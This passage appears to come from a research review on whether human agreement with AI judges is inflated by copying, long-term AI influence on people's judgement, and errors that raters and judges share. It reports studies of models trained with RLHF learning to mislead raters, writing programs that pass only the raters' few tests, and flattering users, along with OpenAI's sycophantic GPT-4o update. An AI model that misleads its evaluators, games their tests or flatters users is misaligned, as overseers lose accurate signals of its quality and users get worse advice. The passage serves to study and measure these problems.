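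The effect on an agreement rate depends on how many raters copy and how closely the copied model matches the judge. Suppose independent raters agree with a judge 80% of the time and the copied model agrees with it 95% of the time. That is a plausible figure, since GPT-4 and Claude-v1 matched on 94% of first-turn MT-Bench comparisons with ties excluded. Then

measured agreement = 80% + (share of labels copied × 15 points)

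If raters copy 8% of the labels, agreement rises by 1.2 points, which is hard to detect. If they copy 84%, it reaches almost 93%. A study that moved from a platform where raters don't copy to one where copying is widespread could therefore report a large improvement in its judge that came entirely from the copying.

### Keeping human verdicts independent

The simplest protection is blind labelling, in which raters don't see any model's verdict before giving their own. Researchers who also want the benefits of assistance can collect the rater's verdict first, then show the model's suggestion and record the rater's second answer. They should calculate an AI judge's agreement rate from the first answers only. The second answers can still provide better labels for other purposes, and the changes between the two show how persuasive the model is. The MT-Bench study used this order, but holding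 back all of GPT-4's verdicts until the rater had finished would have protected the later votes better.

Raters can also commit to criteria before voting, as *Aligning to Illusions* recommends. A rater who has written down that accuracy matters more than style can check a model's explanation against that standard. This will help less if the rater copies the criteria from a chatbot.

A second protection is a control group of raters who work without AI. Schroeder and colleagues could measure the effect of GPT-4's suggestions only because other workers had labelled the same excerpts without them. Researchers should assign raters to the groups at random, since people who choose to work with AI may differ from those who don't. A small control group is enough to detect an effect as large as the one in that study, but detecting a rise from 85% to 90%, as in the MT-Bench illustration, would take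 about 680 independent comparisons in each group, by the usual formula for comparing two rates.

A control group shows that AI output changed raters' labels, but not whether raters followed the model's reasons or its authority. On checkable items, researchers can plant wrong suggestions and count how many raters accept them, as Jacob Beck and colleagues did. On preference items, they could tell half the raters that the model prefers answer A and the other half that it prefers answer B, with no explanation. If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second choose A, the suggestion alone has produced a 25-point difference. A second round with explanations added would show how much further the arguments shift raters' choices. The researchers would need to tell raters about the deception afterwards.

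Covert use requires other measures. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected none who did, which is encouraging, but they had detected only four of 50 without the request. Blocking copy and paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk, where at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a model and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining personal data. Self-reports are not enough, because every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text, which could also help to screen raters who have to explain their verdicts. For raters who only click, in-person supervision may be the only reliable check.

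Finally, researchers can publish which labels raters made with AI help. For each label, a dataset would record whether the rater saw a suggestion, which model it came from, its format, and whether the rater gave a verdict before or after seeing it. Anyone scoring a new judge could then leave out the aided labels, or compare the judge's agreement with aided and unaided labels. If the MT-Bench votes had this record, readers could tell whether the 85% figure reflects the raters' first verdicts or the ones they gave after reading GPT-4's.

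## Whether everyday use of AI changes how people judge

Blind labelling hides a model's verdict from raters during the session, but it can't remove any effect of years of asking chatbots for advice and reading their explanations. If that experience has changed what people consider a good answer, new labels will agree more with AI judges even when every rater works alone.

Everyday use of AI could change how people write, what they believe and what they rate as good, but only a change in ratings directly affects how often they agree with AI judges. Someone who has picked up a chatbot's phrases may still prefer plain prose from others. The ICLR reviewers may be an example, since they stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary as chatbots made it common. Beliefs affect agreement indirectly, when they bear on the answers being rated. A rater who has learned from a chatbot that the Federal Reserve's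 bond purchases push up mortgage rates will probably favour an answer that repeats the mistake, but this belief won't affect a choice between two travel essays.

### Writing and opinions

Changes in writing are the easiest to see. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) found that such an effect can persist after people stop using ChatGPT. In an experiment with 61 students, those who used it for creative tasks did better than a control group for five days. They lost this advantage when they worked without it on days 7 and 30, but their ideas stayed more alike. This doesn't show that they judged ideas differently, because a student who produces more ordinary ideas may still recognise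 an original one.

Writing with an AI can also shift opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used a GPT-3 writing assistant with a hidden prompt to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone.

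Few participants noticed the slant. Even among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced. The assistant also slightly affected what people said they had thought before the task. A survey that asks raters whether their standards have changed could therefore miss a real change.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same movement toward the assistant's position in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People probably have firmer views about these issues than about social media. Warning participants about the bias did not reduce the shift. But the assistants in both studies were designed to argue one side, which a chatbot helping with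 an email seldom does. The results show that this kind of influence is possible, but not how much of it happens in ordinary use.

### Answers that people give before seeing the AI's

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the experiments most like blind labelling. In one, people saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether they were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. Earlier participants had called 53% of the sets sad, and an AI trained on their answers called 65% sad. Fifty new people first did the task alone and called about 50% sad. They then did 300 more rounds, and in each one they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs.

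When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 33% of the time, which is ordinary anchoring. But the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also changed. They called 51% of the sets of faces sad in the first block of rounds and 61% in the last, because they had picked up the AI's tendency to answer "sad". People who saw other participants' answers instead did not shift in this way.

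The AI's reputation explains part of the effect. When the researchers passed off the AI's answers as a person's, the share of "sad" answers rose to only 55%. It also reached 55% when they passed off people's answers as an AI's.

A drift like this could barely register in an agreement rate. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that people's verdicts are otherwise unrelated to the AI's. If people call 50% of the sets sad, they agree with the AI half the time. If they call 61% sad, agreement is

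(0.65 × 0.61) + (0.35 × 0.39) = 0.53

Cohen's kappa is zero in both cases, so a researcher looking for this kind of influence should also check how often people use each label.

An accurate AI algorithm improved people's judgement in a second task, in which they estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving right. Their own estimates were off by an average of 15.0 percentage points at first, and by 13.5 points while they worked with the algorithm. When they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by two points. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

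Glickman and Sharot's third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a question without a definite answer. People chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They then looked briefly at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. The share hardly changed in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

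Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these changes last, but one of their results suggests that practice alone might undo some of them. The people who first did the face task without AI began with a clear tendency to answer "sad" and lost most of it after the first block.

AI can keep influencing people's judgments after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute had people classify images of tissue samples in a mock medical diagnosis, with recommendations from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. The errors were noticeable, and people could do the task well unaided, but those who had worked with the AI kept making the same errors once the recommendations stopped.

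*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that warnings reduce this effect. Warnings may work better here than in the writing experiments because people have clear criteria for checking a diagnosis but not an opinion. The paper also cites a case from medical practice in which clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions, apparently because they had guessed the criteria behind the predictions. People using a chatbot that explains its verdicts would not have to guess its criteria.

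### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for much longer. Participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale, then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to persuade them. The researchers contacted them again 5 to 10 months later.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed people for only two weeks, but its task was more like labelling. In the study, 53 people rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot with hidden instructions then tried to change some of the ratings, and 47 of the people rated the same acts again at the follow-up.

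| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy attitudes (100-point scale)** | | |
| AI persuader | +12.9 | +1.9 |
| Human persuader | +7.3 | +0.4 |
| **Immorality ratings (nine-point scale)** | | |
| Chatbot arguing for a stricter view | +1.25 | +1.5 |
| Chatbot arguing for a more lenient view | −0.5 | −0.7 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect on policy attitudes remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. People in the attitude study could hardly tell an AI that made false claims from one that didn't, so they may carry some of those claims into later factual ratings.

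The moral ratings seem more durable, although two weeks is a much easier test. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over that time, but ratings two weeks later do not differ significantly from those right after the conversation. The design also makes it hard to attribute the effect to the chatbot, which always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Ratings stayed the same after neutral conversations, but this is a weak check because they averaged near the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

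The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts. AI use may therefore change how people rate an item on one scale but not how they rate the same item on another. For example, a rater who has adopted a chatbot's idea of accuracy might still judge tone as before.

Everyday chatbots usually aren't instructed to persuade, but people talk to them many times, which could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over a month of conversations with AI. The AI helped them during the sessions, but their independent reasoning did not improve. Their rate of agreeing with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, which may be because they deferred to it more or because they found that it was usually right.

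Two other studies examine whether talking to an AI changes what people like. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that support from an AI shifts people's later preferences even when they did not choose it. Its first three experiments asked about preferences immediately after the conversation, so the shift could be short-lived. In the three-week study *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to no AI or to 12 conversations with an AI that was sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), challenging or neutral. The sycophantic AI made human interaction less satisfying over time. People who get used to such treatment might also give lower ratings to answers that contradict them, but people can prefer talking to an AI without preferring its verdicts.

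None of these experiments had people relabel old chatbot answers years later, or compared heavy users with non-users as raters. *PRISM-X* returned to the same people after two years but relied on self-reports. The study by Jakesch and colleagues gives reason to distrust self-reports, because participants' recollections shifted.

### People and models learning from each other

AI models also learn from people, so each can influence the other. Qiu and colleagues modeled a group that shares one AI adviser. In their model, too much mutual trust makes everyone confident in a false estimate. They call this state *lock-in*, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives disappear.

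They also simulated the process with written opinions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with views on a contested topic, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, an adviser played by the same model read all the opinions and returned a summary, and the simulated people revised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the range. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to about 0.9.

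The simulation shows how conformity can arise when an adviser only repeats a group's views back to it. It is weak evidence of how quickly real people would conform, because a language model played everyone, the researchers told it how much to trust the adviser, and it received no new evidence from outside.

The real ChatGPT conversations in which Qiu and colleagues found signs of falling variety come from WildChat, a public collection with about 167,000 users. To measure variety, the researchers arranged the concepts in a tree, from general to specific, and calculated how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be:

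variety = 1 − log(average of T ÷ B) ÷ log(T)

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the number in the smallest branch that contains both chosen concepts. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest branch containing any two choices has 1,000, variety is 0.5. If the only branch containing both is the whole tree, variety is 1.

The researchers focused on the days when a new GPT version replaced an old one. Most other influences, such as a changing mix of users, act gradually, so a sudden change in the trend points to the new version.

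Even so, the drops in variety on those days don't show that people and models were narrowing each other's views. A new version may be better at some tasks and so attract different requests. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why variety dropped, and they don't know whether OpenAI trained the new versions on these conversations. A randomised experiment would give stronger evidence, and they suggest running one with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's output for some users.

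### When variety survives

Mathematical models of homogenisation, the loss of variety when many people use the same AI, help separate changes in writing from changes in taste. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* by Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), each user has a fixed preference for how a piece of work should turn out, and can accept the AI's default version, spend effort explaining what they want, or do the work alone. People with common tastes accept the default because it is close to what they wanted, and people with very unusual tastes work alone. Those in between end up with work furthest from their preferences, because explaining fully what they want would take too much effort.

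The finished work therefore varies less than people's tastes do. If developers train the next AI on that work, its default reflects an even narrower range, and the cycle repeats. When everyone has to use the AI and there is a limit to how unusual tastes can be, all the work eventually becomes identical. Letting people opt out prevents this, because those with unusual tastes keep adding distinctive work to the training data. Castro and colleagues find that variety can also recover if the effort needed to explain one's preferences falls fast enough. In their simulations, adding selected human-made work helps too.

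Nobody's taste changes in this model, so even if all the work became identical, blind raters would judge old pairs of answers as they did before. More uniform writing on the web is therefore weak evidence that raters have moved toward AI judges.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, let people's own style change. In the long run, each writer settles at

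style = (1 − conformity) × preferred style + conformity × AI's style

where conformity ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer prefers to use a certain phrase in 10% of paragraphs, another in 30%, and the AI uses it in 40%. With conformity of 0.5, the writers settle at 25% and 35%, so the gap between them halves. If developers keep retraining the AI on what the two write, the AI settles at 20% and the writers at 15% and 25%.

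The writers are ten points apart in both cases. Retraining changes the style they move toward but doesn't bring them closer together. When their preferences differ and they conform equally, the gap disappears only if they conform completely. Personalised models that learn partly from each writer can also preserve their differences.

Thejaswi and colleagues apply this formula only to style. If tastes followed it too, raters would agree more with each other as well as with the AI, and who moved would depend on whether the AI was retrained. Without retraining, the writers in the example move by 15 and 5 points and the AI doesn't move. With retraining, each writer moves by 5 points and the AI moves by 20.

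### Who could still be an unexposed rater

The simplest test would compare ordinary raters with people whom AI has not influenced, but such people are hard to find now that more than a billion people use AI. About a quarter of surveyed US adults and over half of surveyed UK adults report using it daily, according to *Tailored to you* (2026). People who rarely or never use AI still come across AI text and images online, and in the Stable Diffusion experiment, even brief looks at AI images changed people's choices.

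Non-users may also differ from users in age, education, income or language, and any of these can affect how they judge an answer. Suppose younger raters agree with an AI judge 82% of the time and older raters 70%, whether or not they use AI. If five in six users are young but only one in three non-users is, users will agree with the judge 80% of the time and non-users 74%. The six-point gap would look like an effect of using AI, but it would come entirely from the difference in age.

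Researchers can compare users and non-users of the same age and education, but matching them on taste is harder. People who like how chatbots write are more likely to use them, so their high agreement with an AI judge may be a cause of their use rather than a result of it.

Labels from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 avoid this problem, but few of them are for answers like those today's chatbots give. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so some of the graduate students who cast MT-Bench votes in 2023 had probably already used it.

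Random assignment would address the differences between users and non-users. The sycophancy study shows that a three-week trial with a no-AI group is practical, and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* includes a month-long study of daily use, run with OpenAI. Participants in such a trial could judge the same pairs of old chatbot answers at the start and the end, and researchers could count how many verdicts moved toward those of the chatbot each participant had used. The no-AI group would need a comparable task. The sycophancy study gave its no-AI group no task between the first and last surveys, so the groups also differed in how much time they spent discussing personal problems.

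Such a trial could work even if every rater had already used chatbots, provided it assigned different chatbots to different groups. If use changes how people judge, each group should move toward its own chatbot's verdicts on pairs where the chatbots disagree. Such pairs may be rare, since leading models often agree. A trial of a few weeks could also miss changes that take years, and people who already use a chatbot every day may have changed before the trial began.

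## How training can make raters and judges share the same errors

Agreement can rise even if raters and AI judges keep the same standards and skills, because the answers they judge have changed. Developers train chatbots to write answers that win approval. Some of these answers win approval because they are better, and others because their mistakes are harder to notice. When a rater and an AI judge both miss the same mistake, it counts as agreement.

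Suppose a rater and a judge each mark 100 answers as right or wrong, and each marks 80 of them correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 answers: 64 that both mark correctly and 4 that both get wrong. If they make their errors on the same 20 answers, they agree on all 100, and each is still correct on only 80. At this level of accuracy,

agreement = 60% + 2 × (share of answers that both get wrong)

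Each shared error adds two points to the agreement rate because it replaces two disagreements, one where only the rater was wrong and one where only the judge was wrong. Cohen's kappa also rises, from 0.36 to 1 if the two verdicts are equally common.

### From ratings to answers and back

People rate a set of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those ratings. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People rate the new answers, and developers use those ratings to train the next reward model or to test the next AI judge.

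A weakness in raters' judgment can spread to the reward model, the chatbot and the AI judge. If hurried raters tend to trust answers that contain a quotation, the reward model will score such answers highly and the chatbot will add more quotations, including invented ones. In the next round, the raters will accept more wrong answers, even though they trust quotations no more than before. An AI judge trained on similar ratings will probably accept them too.

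A slight preference for flattery among raters can be enough to make a chatbot flatter users more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases flattery if flattering answers are more common among the chatbot's highest-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, if a fifth of all its answers flatter the user but two fifths of the top-scoring ones do, training toward the top scores will produce more flattery. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) provides some direct evidence that people and models share weaknesses. It found that model-written arguments about answers to commonsense questions shifted the plausibility ratings of both people and language models.

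In the crossed comparison of old and new models and labels, this route would appear only in the item part, because raters and judges who evaluated the old answers again would give the same verdicts as before.

### The 2024 experiment and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this process on questions with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings. In one task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs. People judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and they earned more when their verdicts were correct.

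| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

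Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

The programming reward is the closest thing in the study to an AI judge. Wen and colleagues noticed that raters checked a program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, against 0.63 between two raters, which makes it an almost human-level judge by the usual standard. Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. Training on the reward produced programs that were harder to read but good at passing the few tests a rater would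 write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easier to find.

Later work casts doubt on how typical these results are. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right even though it can't learn to be right. When the researchers reran the training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

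They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. This tested only the first row in the table and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the programming result.

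On the same page, the original researchers reply that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that real raters with little time can't check a long article either. The second point is fair, but hurried raters can at least look at the article, which this reward model was not given. The story results therefore show what can happen when the reward barely depends on the truth, and they are weak evidence about well-built training. Wen and colleagues' own comparison fits this reading, since models they trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when wrong.

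Chandna and colleagues accept that the problem has occurred in a real product trained on user feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Neither check revealed the flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

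### Whether AI judges share people's taste for flattery

People rate flattering advice more highly, at least when it concerns themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a dispute and imagined being the user. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. In both, participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not take their side. The flattery also made them surer that they were right (by 25% in the live conversations) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 10%).

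Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people with AI judges directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o produced two versions of an answer to each, one flattering the user. The majority of three raters preferred the flattering version about half the time. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

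On these pairs, the judges had a strong preference for flattery that the raters lacked. This difference limits agreement, because a judge that picks the flattering answer 80% of the time can match raters who pick it 50% of the time on at most 70% of pairs. The raters' indifference does not necessarily contradict the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, because these raters were reading compliments to somebody else. Users who rate advice about their own lives may have preferences much closer to those of the AI judges.

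People and models can favor flattering answers equally often and still make different errors. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. Choosing at random would have produced disagreement on about half.

The pattern is similar for formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the version with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges preferred it more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points, and the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate. The study had just two annotators and 30 pairs, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

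How much raters reward agreement also depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preferences in which the user had made a claim. They calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often raters preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
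|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users, judging answers to their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Many of the users' claims were valid, so some of this agreement was deserved. The last column is more worrying for Chatbot Arena, because its users often preferred the answer that supported them when they were wrong. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI model to grade the answers, so the measurement could also contain errors that models share.

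The same study also shows how an AI judge can teach flattery without any human rater. The researchers had a model write grading rubrics for desirable qualities, without mentioning flattery. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. They then trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such qualities, and on opposite rubrics for comparison. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained on the original rubrics and 36.9% when trained on the opposite ones. This 3-point gap, up from 0.3 points after ten steps, is still small, and the researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they were likely to produce it. With randomly chosen qualities, the effect went in both directions.

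Most flattery probably begins before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. When the models had learned only from web text and example answers, their flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Removing the bias from human ratings would therefore leave most of the flattery in these models. The models are small, though, and the result doesn't rule out larger effects from user feedback like OpenAI's.

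### Who labelled the preference data

According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), the preference labels for one of those three models, Tülu 3, came from GPT-4-class judges rather than people. Such judges also labelled UltraFeedback, another common dataset, while human raters labelled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. If researchers train or test a judge on a mixture of such datasets and call the labels human, part of the agreement they measure is between one model and another.

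SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million pairs of answers, shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built it from more than 40 public sources, and their paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how each part was labeled.

| Part | Who decided which answer was better |
|---|---|
| First stage, "gold" labels | People, who could consult search engines and language models |
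| First stage, "silver" labels | A group of language models, shown similar pairs with gold labels |
| Second stage | Language models and a reward model from the first stage, with no people |

The first stage produced about a million pairs, including the silver ones, so people checked at most 2.5% of the collection. For each pair, a language model first drafted a description of what a good answer needs and a guideline for choosing. The people labelling the gold pairs could edit these drafts, and the rules forbade them to rely fully on a model. Liu and colleagues say they still count this as "human annotation". But the labels are less independent of AI than blind labels, and nobody has published how often the assistance changed a verdict.

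The gold stage began with an existing collection of about 80,000 pairs, which combines several datasets, including HelpSteer2. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who studied reward models trained on that collection, call its preferred answers "human-chosen", but that description is hard to verify because the collection has mixed origins.

In the second stage, pairs that initially had no human labels kept their existing labels if the reward model was confident enough. This filtering works well only if the labels and the model make different errors. The 100 verdicts from the first example can illustrate this, with the original labels in place of the rater and the reward model in place of the judge. If their errors are independent, the two agree on 68 pairs, and 64 of those pairs (94%) have correct labels. If they share all their errors, the filter keeps all 100 pairs, including 20 with wrong labels.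 A new judge with the same errors would then score 100% on the filtered data.

### Whether agreement and correctness rise together

Researchers can detect shared errors by including checkable items and counting separately how often the rater and the judge are both right and both wrong. Suppose agreement on 100 such items rises from 68% to 80%. Two very different changes could explain it:

| | Before | Both improve | Errors become shared |
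|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of each | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Both right | 64% | 79% | 70% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 1% | 10% |

Agreement rises in both the middle and last columns, but correctness rises only in the middle one. In the last column, the share of items that the rater and the judge both get wrong more than doubles. Detecting a rise from 4% to 10% would take about 280 items in each round, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. The researcher should use the same questions in both rounds, with answers from before and after training, because harder questions can also make two independent judges get the same items wrong.

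Tests that report agreement and correctness side by side already exist, though on different items. One of them, PPE, has a set of human votes and a set of questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues report the following scores for reward models:

| Reward model | Match with human votes | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias, 8B | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 65.3% | 68.3% |
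| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 70.6% | 75.1% |

Both scores rise from the smaller to the larger Skywork model, which is reassuring about the larger one despite the mixed origin of its training labels. ArmoRM matches people slightly better than OffsetBias but is less often correct, so a developer who looked only at the human votes would choose the less accurate of the two. We can't tell from these scores how often people and a model were wrong together, because that requires human verdicts and known answers for the same items. The label "agreement" also needs checking, because a table in *RewardBench 2* (2025) separates tests of correctness from tests of agreement but uses one symbol for agreement with people and agreement with AI judges.

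Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, propose using a small set of trusted items to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. When the researchers allowed for shared errors, up to 28% of their comparisons no longer showed a significant difference between two systems. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of a judge and a model against known answers, because judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves, which led them to overrate weaker models.

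The trusted items also have to be ones where the error in question is likely. Arithmetic problems and the difficult questions in JudgeBench reveal little about flattery. A better test would use prompts in which the user confidently states something false, and count how often raters and judges prefer the answer that agrees with the user. People with plenty of time and access to the full source should determine the correct answers, as they did for the story questions that Wen and colleagues used.

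### Why the check stops at taste and morals

Nobody can count how often a rater and a judge are both wrong about which of two poems is better, because no answer key exists. Good results on checkable items are no substitute for that count, since a judge and a rater may both be excellent at spotting false dates and still both overrate elegant phrasing. Their agreement about the poems would look the same whether they had recognised quality or been swayed by the phrasing.

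Cheng, Lee and colleagues used a public verdict as the answer key for moral judgments on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, and AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This is good evidence that models are more indulgent than that community. But the verdict is itself a form of agreement among people, so comparing models with it can't reveal a moral error that most of those people share. The same limit applies to the "invalid" moral claims in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, since somebody had to decide that they were invalid.

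Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing whether verdicts stay the same when the question is framed differently, to separate shared assessment from shared noise. If raters and a judge both change their verdicts when the wording changes, their agreement means little. But a rater who always prefers to hear that they were right will pass this test, and so will a judge trained to share that preference.
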